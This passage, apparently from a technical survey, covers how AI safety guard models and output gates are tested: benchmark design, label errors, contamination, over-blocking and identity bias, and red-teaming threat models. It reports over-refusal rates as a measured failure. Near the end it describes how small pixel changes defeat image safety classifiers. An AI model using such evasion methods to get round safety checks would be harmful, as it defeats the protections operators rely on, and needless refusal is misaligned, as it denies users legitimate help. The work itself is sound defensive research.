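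Some test items come from real use. ToxicChat, for example, consists of questions that people asked a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, uses it as one of three test sets. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models it ranks.

Other test-set builders write or generate items. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, then had the language model GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. One harmful prompt asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations, which are reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. The user is therefore asking for help with misleading accounts. Few lay annotators would know the term, so domain experts labelled the 2,275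 test items.

Whoever builds a test set also chooses its mix of harmful and harmless items. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven sets, half of them harmful, so that a moderator could not score well by flagging everything. Precision on a balanced set like this will be far higher than on live traffic, where harmful items are rarer.

Reports often average a guard's scores on many test sets into one figure. GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has 40 test sets, and IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* gives 86% as the best score among the company's own guards. The average doesn't show which policies a guard handles badly. It also depends on how the sets are weighted. Artificial Analysis gives its set of 450 prompts the same weight as its set of 5,083, whereas Na weights sets by size. Na's ResponseGuard beat a larger reasoning guard by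 77.31 to 76.56 on responses, but two sets supplied about two thirds of the text items, and the reasoning guards were slightly ahead on the three smaller text sets.

### Labels for prompts and labels for responses

One exchange can carry several labels. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) uses the same three as WildGuard, which record whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. An output gate should release a refusal even when the request is harmful. A test that scores the guard on flagging the request doesn't measure whether it releases such refusals or catches harmful answers to innocent questions.

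Many published scores are for prompts alone. Artificial Analysis left the response slot empty for every guard, even though one of its sets, WildGuardTest, has labels for responses. Of Hu's seven sets, only BeaverTails consists entirely of prompts paired with responses. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports results for prompts and responses separately, using five sets for prompts and four for responses.

There is some evidence that a guard model's scores on prompts don't carry over to responses. On the expert-labelled set, Choi and colleagues' guard led WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, which suggests that the same score means different things for each.

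Harmful responses are also harder to collect, because current models refuse most harmful requests. Choi and colleagues generated theirs with an early version of Mistral-7B because older models comply more readily. A gate on a newer model will have to classify longer and more capable answers.

### Fourteen guards on 79,331 prompts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared 14 open guards on 79,331 prompts from four public sets. About 55% of the prompts are labelled unsafe. The table gives results for six of the guards. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision, and the last row shows a hypothetical guard that flags every prompt.

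| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% | 0.761 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% | 0.734 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% | 0.468 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% | 0.380 |
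| Flags everything | – | 100% | 54.7% | 100% | 0.707 |

(The paper's charts of the four counts do not match its table for most guards. For GPT-OSS Safeguard they imply a false-positive rate of 21%.)

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider misses worse than false positives. Qwen3Guard has the highest recall, 83.97%, but it also flags nearly half of the prompts labelled safe. A guard that flagged every prompt would have higher recall than Qwen3Guard and a higher F1 score than eight of the 14 real guards.

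Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on the testers' decision to count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 46.75% and raises precision to 89.12%, which would put the guard tenth. *Safety Reconstructed* similarly found that Qwen3Guard had the best average area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, but a lower F1 score than another guard on two prompt sets.

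The larger guards were not reliably better than the smaller ones. The correlation between size and recall was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with 14 guards. The two largest missed two thirds and three quarters of the unsafe prompts, though they had far fewer false positives than the leaders. Size is therefore a poor basis for choosing a guard. The comparison can't show whether enlarging a given guard would improve it, because the guards come from different companies, with different training data and policies.

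The labels are less reliable than the size of the test set suggests. About 85% of the prompts, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts and are labelled unsafe if the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored them above 0.5. For these prompts, the test measures agreement with another classifier. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of unsafe prompts fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, although its verdicts had not changed. The ranking of the leading guards by recall changed little.

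Differences in policy probably account for some of the misses. Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profane ones, as we would expect from a guard whose policy tolerates swearing. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard relies on keywords, but profanity is the easiest category to catch with keywords.

### Test sets built from written policies

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; conference version published as *PolyGuard*) builds its test set from policy documents. An automated agent gathered more than 150 of them in eight domains, including finance, law, education and human resources, and GPT-4o helped to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break a given rule, and a further prompt turned each into a safe counterpart on the same topic. The set has more than 100,000 items, including statements,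 questions, instructions and conversations.

A test of 19 guards found that they tended to miss violations rather than flag acceptable content. In finance, WildGuard had a recall of 77.1% and an F1 score of 86.5%, which together imply a precision of about 98%. On computer code, it caught only half of the violations. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 12.7% of violations in the messaging part of the social media domain and none in finance.

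Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall in law, 86.6%, but its F1 score of 62.2% implies a precision just under 50%, which is no better than flagging at random on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. Its successor, Llama Guard 3 (8B), caught 49.2% of the violations in law and only 7.5% in code, where Llama Guard 2 had caught 36%. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions of a guard cover more risks but can get worse at detecting common ones.

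The tendency towards misses may have causes other than developers setting their thresholds too high. A guard with no rule against unfair hiring will release text that breaks such a rule, whatever its threshold. The labels also rest largely on what the generating model was told to write, so an example could be labelled unsafe even if it didn't break the rule it was meant to break.

A platform's own policy can be just as unfamiliar to a guard. Roblox, an online gaming company, built a test on its detailed rules. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some guards scored below 30% F1 on it, and that those that struggled included guards competitive on general test sets. One response is to train guards on policies that users supply, as Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) do in *DynaGuard*. Their DynaBench set is for training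 and testing such guards.

### Which errors a moderator makes, and whether it can identify them

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, measures false positives and misses separately, and both rates vary widely among general-purpose language models used as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. These tendencies can depend on how the tester words the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of error switched in four of 12 combinations of model and test set.

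Four dedicated guards all had lower false positive rates than the general models' average of 33%. They were also better calibrated. On sets with no known overlap with their training data, their expected calibration error averaged 0.13, against 0.205 for the general models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and most of the harms in BeaverTails fall outside it.

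Hu also tested abstention, in which a moderator hands its least confident verdicts to a human reviewer. This should make the remaining automatic verdicts more accurate if low confidence predicts error. With half of the items going to reviewers, the error rate on the other half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 24.7%, because it was confident about many of its misses. A service could rarely have people review half of its outputs, so the gains in practice would be smaller.

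Each of the seven sets has about 100 harmful items, so a measured miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Hu's averages across the sets are more reliable than the results for any one set.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

Test-set contamination occurs when a guard's training data include the test items or close copies of them. The guard can then score well on items it has memorized but could not otherwise classify correctly. Hu notes that the guards WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlap with the test sets of the same names, and reports those results separately.

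Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of contamination by testing ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. All ten guards did worse on the new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

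Some of the gap arises because harmful prompts make up a larger share of the new prompts than of the public ones. Of the new prompts, 135 are harmful, while the public part includes about 500 harmless conversations. A guard that released everything would be right on 7% of the new prompts and roughly 40% of the public ones (the paper's prompt counts do not quite add up, so the second figure is approximate). This difference in mix could explain much of the drop for a guard that flags very little. It can't explain most of the drop for Qwen3Guard, which was right on 82% of all harmful prompts and 91% of all harmless ones.

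The new prompts are also harder. Many phrase the request in business or research language, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the labels are debatable too. In one example, a user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. The question could be the start of a fraud, but many companies would want their chatbot to answer it.

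Young therefore treats contamination as only one possible explanation. A cleaner test would reword the public prompts without changing what they ask for or the mix of classes. A guard that had memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded prompts, while one that merely struggles with business language should not.

Llama Guard 3 (8B)'s miss rate depends heavily on the test set. It missed 34.5% of harmful items in Hu's test and 78% in Young's. In GuardSet-X, its miss rate ranged from 30% on cybersecurity to 92.5% on code.

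### Real and generated images

There are fewer broad comparisons of image classifiers. UnsafeBench (2024) is still useful because it separates real photographs from generated pictures. Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search a large collection of web images and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results, and the team dropped the 2,786 they could not classify.

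On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion filter had an F1 score of 0.833 for web images and 0.727 for generated ones. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which were trained only on real images, also scored lower on generated images, by 0.105 and 0.054 respectively. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, scored 0.692 on web images and 0.815 on generated ones. This difference suggests that the training data mattered, although F1 can also shift with the share of unsafe images in each group.

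Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified generated images looked like paintings or combined several pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, they made painted and tiled versions of real images that the classifiers had judged correctly. After discarding versions whose content had changed, they had 153 variations of 17 originals. Accuracy generally fell as the painted style grew stronger and the grids larger. The sample is small, but the method changes one feature at a time, unlike the comparison between web and gallery images.

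Lexica's pictures came from generators of that period, so the size of the gap may be different today. Newer work has moved towards guards for images and text together. *SafeAtlas-VL*, which offers a large data set and a family of such guards, reports that its guard with 8 billion parameters has an F1 score about 4% above the previous best. Na's test suite also includes an image-based set, but it scores responses, not generated pictures. Neither result updates the comparison between the photographs a classifier learned from and the generated pictures it has to check, which is the comparison that matters most for an image generator's gate.

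### When a classifier selects the test items

The detector whose recall Wang and colleagues corrected from 97% to 30% scored images for sexual content in DiffusionDB, their collection of 14 million pictures that users had made with Stable Diffusion. It flagged few of them, so the team made flagged images up to half of the 5,000 that they checked by hand. Their published rates imply roughly these counts:

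| | Violates | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 788 | 1,712 | 2,500 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 2,477 | 2,500 |

Recall in this sample is 788/811, or 97%. But unflagged images were about 80 times as common as flagged ones in the full collection, a ratio that follows from the size of the correction. Each of the 23 misses therefore stands for about 80 times as many images as each of the 788 catches:

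corrected recall = 788 / (788 + 23 × 80) ≈ 30%

The correction has a wide margin of error because it multiplies a small count by a large number. From chance variation in the 23 misses alone, the true recall could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. A prompt detector had a similar but smaller drop, from 96% to 67%.

The same thing happens whenever a classifier's flags make an item more likely to enter the test set. If TP and FN are the numbers of violations that the classifier catches and misses in the full traffic, and the tester samples unflagged items at k times the rate of flagged ones, then

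measured recall = TP / (TP + k × FN)

Any k below 1 makes measured recall too high. At k = 0, when the tester labels only flagged items, measured recall is 100% for any classifier that catches something. Precision stays correct because it depends only on flagged items. The measured false-positive rate is also too high. In the DiffusionDB sample it is 41%, and the same correction brings it below 1%.

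Using one classifier to select test items can also favour others that resemble it. Choi and colleagues used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to choose some of their training prompts from real conversations. If a tester chose harmful test items this way, the test set would contain few of the violations that the service misses, and any guard that misses the same violations would score higher than it should. Deliberately collecting a classifier's mistakes makes that classifier look worse than it is.

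### Disputed labels and changing policies

The correct answer is often a matter of opinion. Qu and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa for this set was 0.47, which, given the mix of labels, means that two annotators agreed on roughly two thirds of the images. Scoring uses the majority label, but a classifier whose output matches the minority label on a borderline image may not be making a meaningful error.

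Label errors also limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. Suppose 2% of the items labelled acceptable violate the policy. A perfect gate would flag them all, so its measured false-positive rate would be 2%. A gate that had learned the annotators' mistakes would score better. No result from that set could support a claim of 0.5% until someone rechecked the disputed items.

Some dataset builders use other models to check the labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 items, and both agreed closely with the existing labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). This is good evidence that Hu converted the original sets' labels faithfully, though models can share mistakes. For their training data, Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of three language models put it in exactly the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialist items. In a test set, such a filter would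 raise scores by removing many of the borderline cases that are hardest for a gate to classify.

Labels can also go out of date. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI reused a moderation test set it had released in 2022. It applied its current internal policies but had to adapt one to account for changes since the release. Without that step, a guard that correctly followed the new policy would have scored lower for doing so.

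Applying several policies remains difficult even when the labels are current. On OpenAI's internal multi-policy test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was 46.3% accurate, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for the company's internal classifier. An operator with its own policy therefore needs a sample of its own outputs, labelled under the current version of that policy, before it can say much about how well its gate performs.

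## Tests for over-blocking

When a chatbot fails to answer a harmless question, either the model refused the request (over-refusal) or the gate suppressed an acceptable answer (over-blocking). Raising the gate's threshold can reduce over-blocking if the threshold is too low, but it won't fix a model that is too cautious, which may need retraining.

### Running the gate on stored outputs

To separate the two errors, a tester can switch the gate off, send the model acceptable requests and store every output. Reviewers label the stored outputs against the policy, counting refusals as acceptable, and the tester then runs the gate on them.

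Suppose the model refuses 60 of 1,000 acceptable requests and answers the other 940 acceptably, and the gate flags 28 of those answers. The over-refusal rate is 6%, and the gate's false-positive rate on answers is 3%. A test of the whole service would show only that 8.8% of the requests went unanswered. If the developer retrained the model to refuse only 10 of the requests, the gate would receive 50 additional answers, probably on more delicate subjects than the rest. If it flagged 10 of them as well as the original 28, its false-positive rate would rise to 3.8% without any change to the gate.

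A fair comparison of two gates uses the same stored outputs for both. A streaming gate should receive them piece by piece, as it would in use. A probe reads the generating model's activations, so that model has to process the stored text again to produce them.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure of this kind, in which the model generates one output per prompt and every guard then judges that output. But the language models used as guards were told to check whether a user's query breaks the policy, so at least some of the results probably concern requests rather than outputs.

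Tests of over-refusal can also mix the two errors. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues sent prompts to 32 models through public interfaces and counted refusals. If a provider ran a gate behind its interface, the count would include that gate's blocks.

### Contrast sets

Randomly chosen requests rarely trigger a wrong refusal or block, so testers use contrast sets, which are acceptable items that share words or other features with violating ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a harmless sense of a dangerous word ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's private details. It also includes 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones as little as possible. For example, the safe question about killing a Python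 process becomes one about killing a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions when run with its original system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It refused 24 of the 25 questions that mention violence or crime in a safe context, such as a game, but only three of the 25 about public figures and places. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

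Cui and colleagues found XSTest too easy for later models and automated the method. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic prompts, then rewrote each one into five that should be harmless but look suspicious. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a "hard" subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

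Researchers also test guard models on XSTest. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) used it to test LR-GUARD, which they developed from their earlier guard, ARBITER. ARBITER writes the best case for a prompt being safe and the best case for it being unsafe, then decides between them (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026). LR-GUARD is trained to make the same comparison in its internal activations, without writing out the two cases. The table converts the published rates into numbers of prompts.

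| Guard | Safe prompts flagged, of 250 | Unsafe prompts missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 8 | 40 |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1 version) | 9 | 18 |
| LR-GUARD | 10 | 9 |
| ARBITER | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 17 | 45 |
| GradSafe | 24 | 13 |
| RLShield (Llama 2 version) | 29 | 7 |

LR-GUARD's false-positive rate is 4.0%, compared with 4.8% for ARBITER, a difference of two prompts out of 250. With so few prompts, sampling error alone means that LR-GUARD's true rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. All of these guards judged questions without answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about output gates. A direct test would have the guards judge acceptable answers to the same questions.

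### From a contrast set to ordinary traffic

A false-positive rate of 4% on XSTest doesn't mean that a gate would block 4% of acceptable traffic. If a share s of acceptable traffic resembles the contrast set, then

live rate = s × (rate on the contrast set) + (1 − s) × (rate on everything else)

If requests like those in the contrast set make up 0.5% of live traffic, and the classifier wrongly blocks 4% of them and 0.1% of the rest, its over-blocking rate on live traffic is about 0.12%. The tester can't estimate the 0.5% or the 0.1% from the contrast set, so both require a sample of real traffic.

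Choosing test prompts because models wrongly refused them moves the measured refusal rate further from the rate in normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full OR-Bench set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues consider the full set the better guide to normal use, although it too consists entirely of prompts designed to look suspicious.

A low rate on a contrast set can also be misleading. The version of LR-GUARD in the table flagged 5.3% of the acceptable prompts in ToxicChat and 6.1% of those in the test portion of WildGuardMix, the data set it was trained on. On AEGIS2.0, another labelled data set, it flagged 40.1%. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 16.5% there, so much of the excess probably comes from differences in content or labelling policy between the two training sets. XSTest mostly tests whether a guard can interpret suspicious words in context. It gives little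 indication of whether the guard would block the same prompts that a particular operator would.

Testing on mostly harmless material avoids some of these problems. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, generated ten images from the definition of each of 26,204 nouns for objects in the dictionary database WordNet. The safety filter described earlier blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 images, or 1.76%.

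Some of these blocks were clearly wrong, including images for "system clock", while the filter let through explicit pictures for a vulgar noun. Stöckl didn't count correct and incorrect blocks separately, so the 1.76% flag rate shows only that the false-positive rate was at most about 1.8%. Nobody could check the blocked pictures afterwards because the filter had replaced them with black squares. Storing each picture before the filter ran would have allowed that check. The set also has ten images each for a rare tool and a common animal, whereas users ask for some subjects far more often than others.

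### Judging the response instead of the request

A gate that judges only the request has to block every dangerous-looking question, even if the model would have refused it or answered with a warning. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) consider this the main cause of over-refusal in systems that protect multimodal models, which accept both images and text. Their guard, OutGuard, predicts from the model's activations whether the response will be harmful. For training, they labelled a case as harmful only if the model complied with a dangerous request, so refusals and warnings counted as safe.

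Li and Zhan also retrained an existing guard, LoD, on the same labels, which helps separate the effect of the labels from that of OutGuard's design. The results below are for LLaVA 1.6, one of the two models they protected.

| Guard | Safe cases blocked | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| LoD, original | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| LoD, retrained on response labels | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% |

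The new labels account for most of the drop in wrong blocks, but retraining LoD on them also increased its misses. OutGuard had fewer wrong blocks and fewer misses than the retrained LoD. However, OutGuard's rate of wrong blocks rose to 20.8% on material from different sources.

XSTest was much harder for all the guards. Li and Zhan added a generated image to each safe question, and OutGuard's over-refusal rate was 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. The other guards' rates ranged from 71% to 100%. These rates include both blocks by the guard and refusals by the model, so some of the 58% may be LLaVA's own refusals. Even so, judging the response did not solve most of the over-refusal problem on this set.

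### Whether safety requires over-blocking

Kumar and colleagues propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis that any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through must make answers less useful, block more acceptable content or slow the system down. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern among models. Those that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The Spearman correlation between the two shares was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

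Lowering a single classifier's threshold cannot reduce its recall or its false-positive rate, because the lower threshold flags everything the higher one did and possibly more. If the gate receives only the response, some cases, such as the coded riddle described earlier, also involve a true conflict between catching harmful outputs and allowing harmless ones.

One classifier can have both better recall and fewer false positives than another. On XSTest, LR-GUARD flagged fewer safe prompts than GradSafe and missed fewer unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both measures.

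Kumar and colleagues' own results include similar cases. They tested 22 guard configurations on five collections of harmless prompts and five of attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash with a detailed moderation instruction scored at least as well as OpenAI's moderation service on all ten, and better on eight. It was slower, which is a drawback under the hypothesis. But the service from Enkrypt AI, which employs Kumar and colleagues, scored better than the one from Guardrails AI on all ten and was also faster. The results do support the weaker claim that no guard tested was best at everything.

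They also tried three instructions with each of four language models: one simple, one detailed, and one detailed with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The results for Mistral Large show both a trade-off and a plain loss. The harmless prompts come from PHTest, which is a contrast set, and the attacks come from WildJailbreak. If all the PHTest items are acceptable, the published F1 score equals 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share that the guard released, so we can calculate the false-positive rate, 1 − s, from the score.

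| Instruction | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | about 9% | 0.782 |
| Detailed | about 21% | 0.929 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | about 30% | 0.842 |

The detailed instruction caught more attacks and flagged more harmless prompts, much as a lower threshold would. Asking for reasoning made both results worse. The same happened with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the changes were smaller.

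The trade-off between the two errors also varies from model to model. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more toxic prompts but about 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. They also found GPT-4 much safer than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo release they tested, although both refused 12–13% of the hard harmless prompts.

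Labelling errors may account for part of the 0.89 correlation. Cui and colleagues estimate that, if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before moderation, 1.8% of those that passed would still be toxic. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so selecting the hard subset would tend to concentrate them there. A safer model would correctly refuse them, but the test would count each refusal as an error. This would raise the correlation, though the effect may be small because fewer than a tenth of the prompts were actually toxic before moderation.

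The reported trade-off therefore comes mostly from the models and classifiers that the teams tested. An operator who finds over-blocking should look for a better classifier or give the gate more context before accepting more misses.

### Unequal over-blocking

An overall false-positive rate can conceal a much higher rate for a particular group or subject. Suppose the gate from the earlier example, which wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable outputs, performs badly on stories with disabled characters:

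| Acceptable outputs | Number | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disabled characters | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All others | 989,000 | 3,995 | 0.4% |
| Total | 999,000 | 4,995 | 0.5% |

The classifier would satisfy a contract that capped the overall rate at 0.5%. Yet a novelist who generated 50 scenes about a disabled character would lose about five of them, while one who wrote about a character without a disability would probably lose none. Reducing the group's rate to 0.4% would lower the overall rate only from 0.5% to 0.4%, so an operator who monitors only the overall rate has little reason to fix the problem.

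A random test sample would probably not reveal the problem either. Among 2,000 acceptable outputs, about 20 would have disabled characters, and there is a 12% chance that the gate would flag none of those 20. Testers therefore need a separate sample for each group they want to check. With 300 acceptable outputs that have disabled characters, they could estimate how often the gate wrongly flags such outputs to within about 3.4 percentage points.

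Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five moderation systems in this way, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used seven data sets and tagged texts related to nine identity groups. For each group i, they calculated

suppression_i = (false-positive rate for group i) / (overall false-positive rate)

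A value above 1 means that the system wrongly flags the group's texts more often than average. In the example, the value is 10%/0.5% = 20. Hate speech often mentions the groups it targets, but correctly flagging it won't make a system appear biased, because false-positive rates ignore violating texts.

The ratio works less well for comparing groups of very different sizes, because the overall rate includes the group itself. If half of all acceptable texts mention women, the ratio for women can't exceed 2, even if every wrongly blocked text mentions women. Comparing each group's rate with the rate for all other acceptable texts avoids this limit. The ratio also doesn't show the level of error, since rates of 0.2% and 0.1% give the same ratio as 40% and 20%.

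The systems wrongly flagged texts about seven of the nine groups more often than other speech, with slight variation between systems. The exceptions were texts about straight people and about Christians. The seven groups included men and white people as well as marginalised groups, so mentioning any identity seems to raise the risk. The systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent, and texts about both gay and straight people as sexual. Proebsting and colleagues connect these errors with stereotypes and word associations. They cite earlier research in which classifiers flagged statements such as "I'm gay" because words like "gay" often appear online in abusive contexts.

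Artistic subjects cause errors too. The systems tended to flag violence in television plots even when it would be acceptable in a US PG-13 film. They made fewer mistakes on AI-related creative texts than on the short user comments that moderation research has traditionally used, which is somewhat reassuring for output gates.

Over-blocking can also vary with the form of a request. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score of 0.978 on one collection of ordinary prompts and 0.112 on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection of ready-made instructions. If all the items are acceptable, the service flagged about 4% of the first collection and 94% of the second. The reason may be that many of the ready-made instructions ask the chatbot to play a role, as many jailbreaks do.

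Refusal rates can also vary across medical subjects. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Llama 3 (8B) refused 90% of the harmless prompts about self-harm but 33% of those about sex. These are refusals by the model, but testers can break down a gate's false positives by subject in the same way.

A test of texts about a group doesn't cover texts written in that group's dialect or language. A gate might correctly release a story about Black characters in standard English and block the same story when the characters speak African American English. The tester can check for this by having writers who know both varieties produce matched versions of acceptable outputs, then counting the pairs in which the gate flags only one version. The same method works for translations, as long as a fluent speaker checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

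Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are harder to test because the correct label is uncertain. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that automated moderation misses how attitudes towards these words vary within communities, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate them. As with the disputed images in UnsafeBench, a majority label would hide disagreement among the annotators. Testers can instead keep each annotator's label and report the false-positive rate as a range. One end is the rate on items that every annotator from the group accepted, and the other is the rate on items that at least one accepted.

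## Tests against people trying to evade the gate

A gate that handles ordinary requests well may still fail against someone who keeps rewriting a request until the answer gets through. Red-teaming measures this weakness by having people or programs try to defeat the gate and recording how often they succeed and how much work it takes.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attackers know about the gate, what they can change, how many tries they get, what they learn from each try and what counts as success. A miss rate measured under attack applies only to attackers who fit that description.

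Test results can depend heavily on what the attackers know. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested the detector that the makers of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images, used to remove sexual pictures. The detector is a small classifier on top of CLIP, the image encoder that the Stable Diffusion filter also uses. It caught 99.6% of explicit pictures before they were altered. A program then changed each picture's colour values by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which viewers would hardly notice. The detector still caught 28.2% of the pictures when the program had access only to the encoder, but none when it also had access to the small classifier.

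Full access is called white-box and partial access grey-box. A black-box attacker can only submit requests and see what comes back. Users of a commercial chatbot usually have black-box access, but they may get thousands of tries unless the provider bans them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has the developer first measure how quickly testers get harmful answers, then adjust the result for the effect of bans.

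A hired team also has less time than all the people who might attack a live service. To compensate, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the thresholds. It also recommends testers who did not build the safeguards, since people on the same team may share blind spots. If testers fail even against a loosened gate, the developer has some margin against better attackers later, but if they succeed, the developer learns little about how the gate performs at its real threshold.

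### Image classifiers under small pixel changes

Croce and colleagues also tested whether training can protect an image encoder against such changes. They started with a standard CLIP encoder, φ_orig, and trained a copy, φ, to keep this quantity small:

max ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all changes δ with no entry larger than ε

Here x is the original picture. Training repeatedly searches for the small change to x that moves its embedding furthest, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The new encoder should therefore give a slightly altered picture nearly the same embedding as the original.

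Croce and colleagues turned each encoder into a detector by giving every test picture the label of the most similar picture in a pool of 1,500, split equally among safe, explicit and intermediate pictures. The attacking program had access to the encoder but not the pool. DreamSim, the second entry in the table, combines several encoders to imitate human judgments of similarity.

| Encoder | Explicit pictures caught | Caught after alteration | Safe pictures labelled explicit |
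|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Robustly trained CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% | 7.2% |

The robust encoder wrongly labelled more safe pictures as explicit, so the comparison is not at equal false-positive rates. The difference of about three percentage points is unlikely to explain a 71-point gap under attack.

An attacker might also want to get safe pictures blocked. When safe pictures were altered for that purpose, standard CLIP labelled 89.2% of them as explicit and robust CLIP labelled 34.2%.

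The 75% is the share of pictures on which one attack failed, and a better attack might succeed on more pictures. In a related test of image similarity, Croce and colleagues found that running their attack for longer made little difference. Showing that no change of a given size can succeed requires a mathematical proof.

These results apply most directly to filters on uploaded pictures. An image generator's gate checks the picture before the user receives it, so the user can influence the pixels only through the prompt. The study doesn't measure how often users evade the gate this way.

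### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attackers see how the gate responds and adjust. Static tests are easy to run and repeatable, which makes them useful for comparing versions of a gate during development, but adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that passed static tests.

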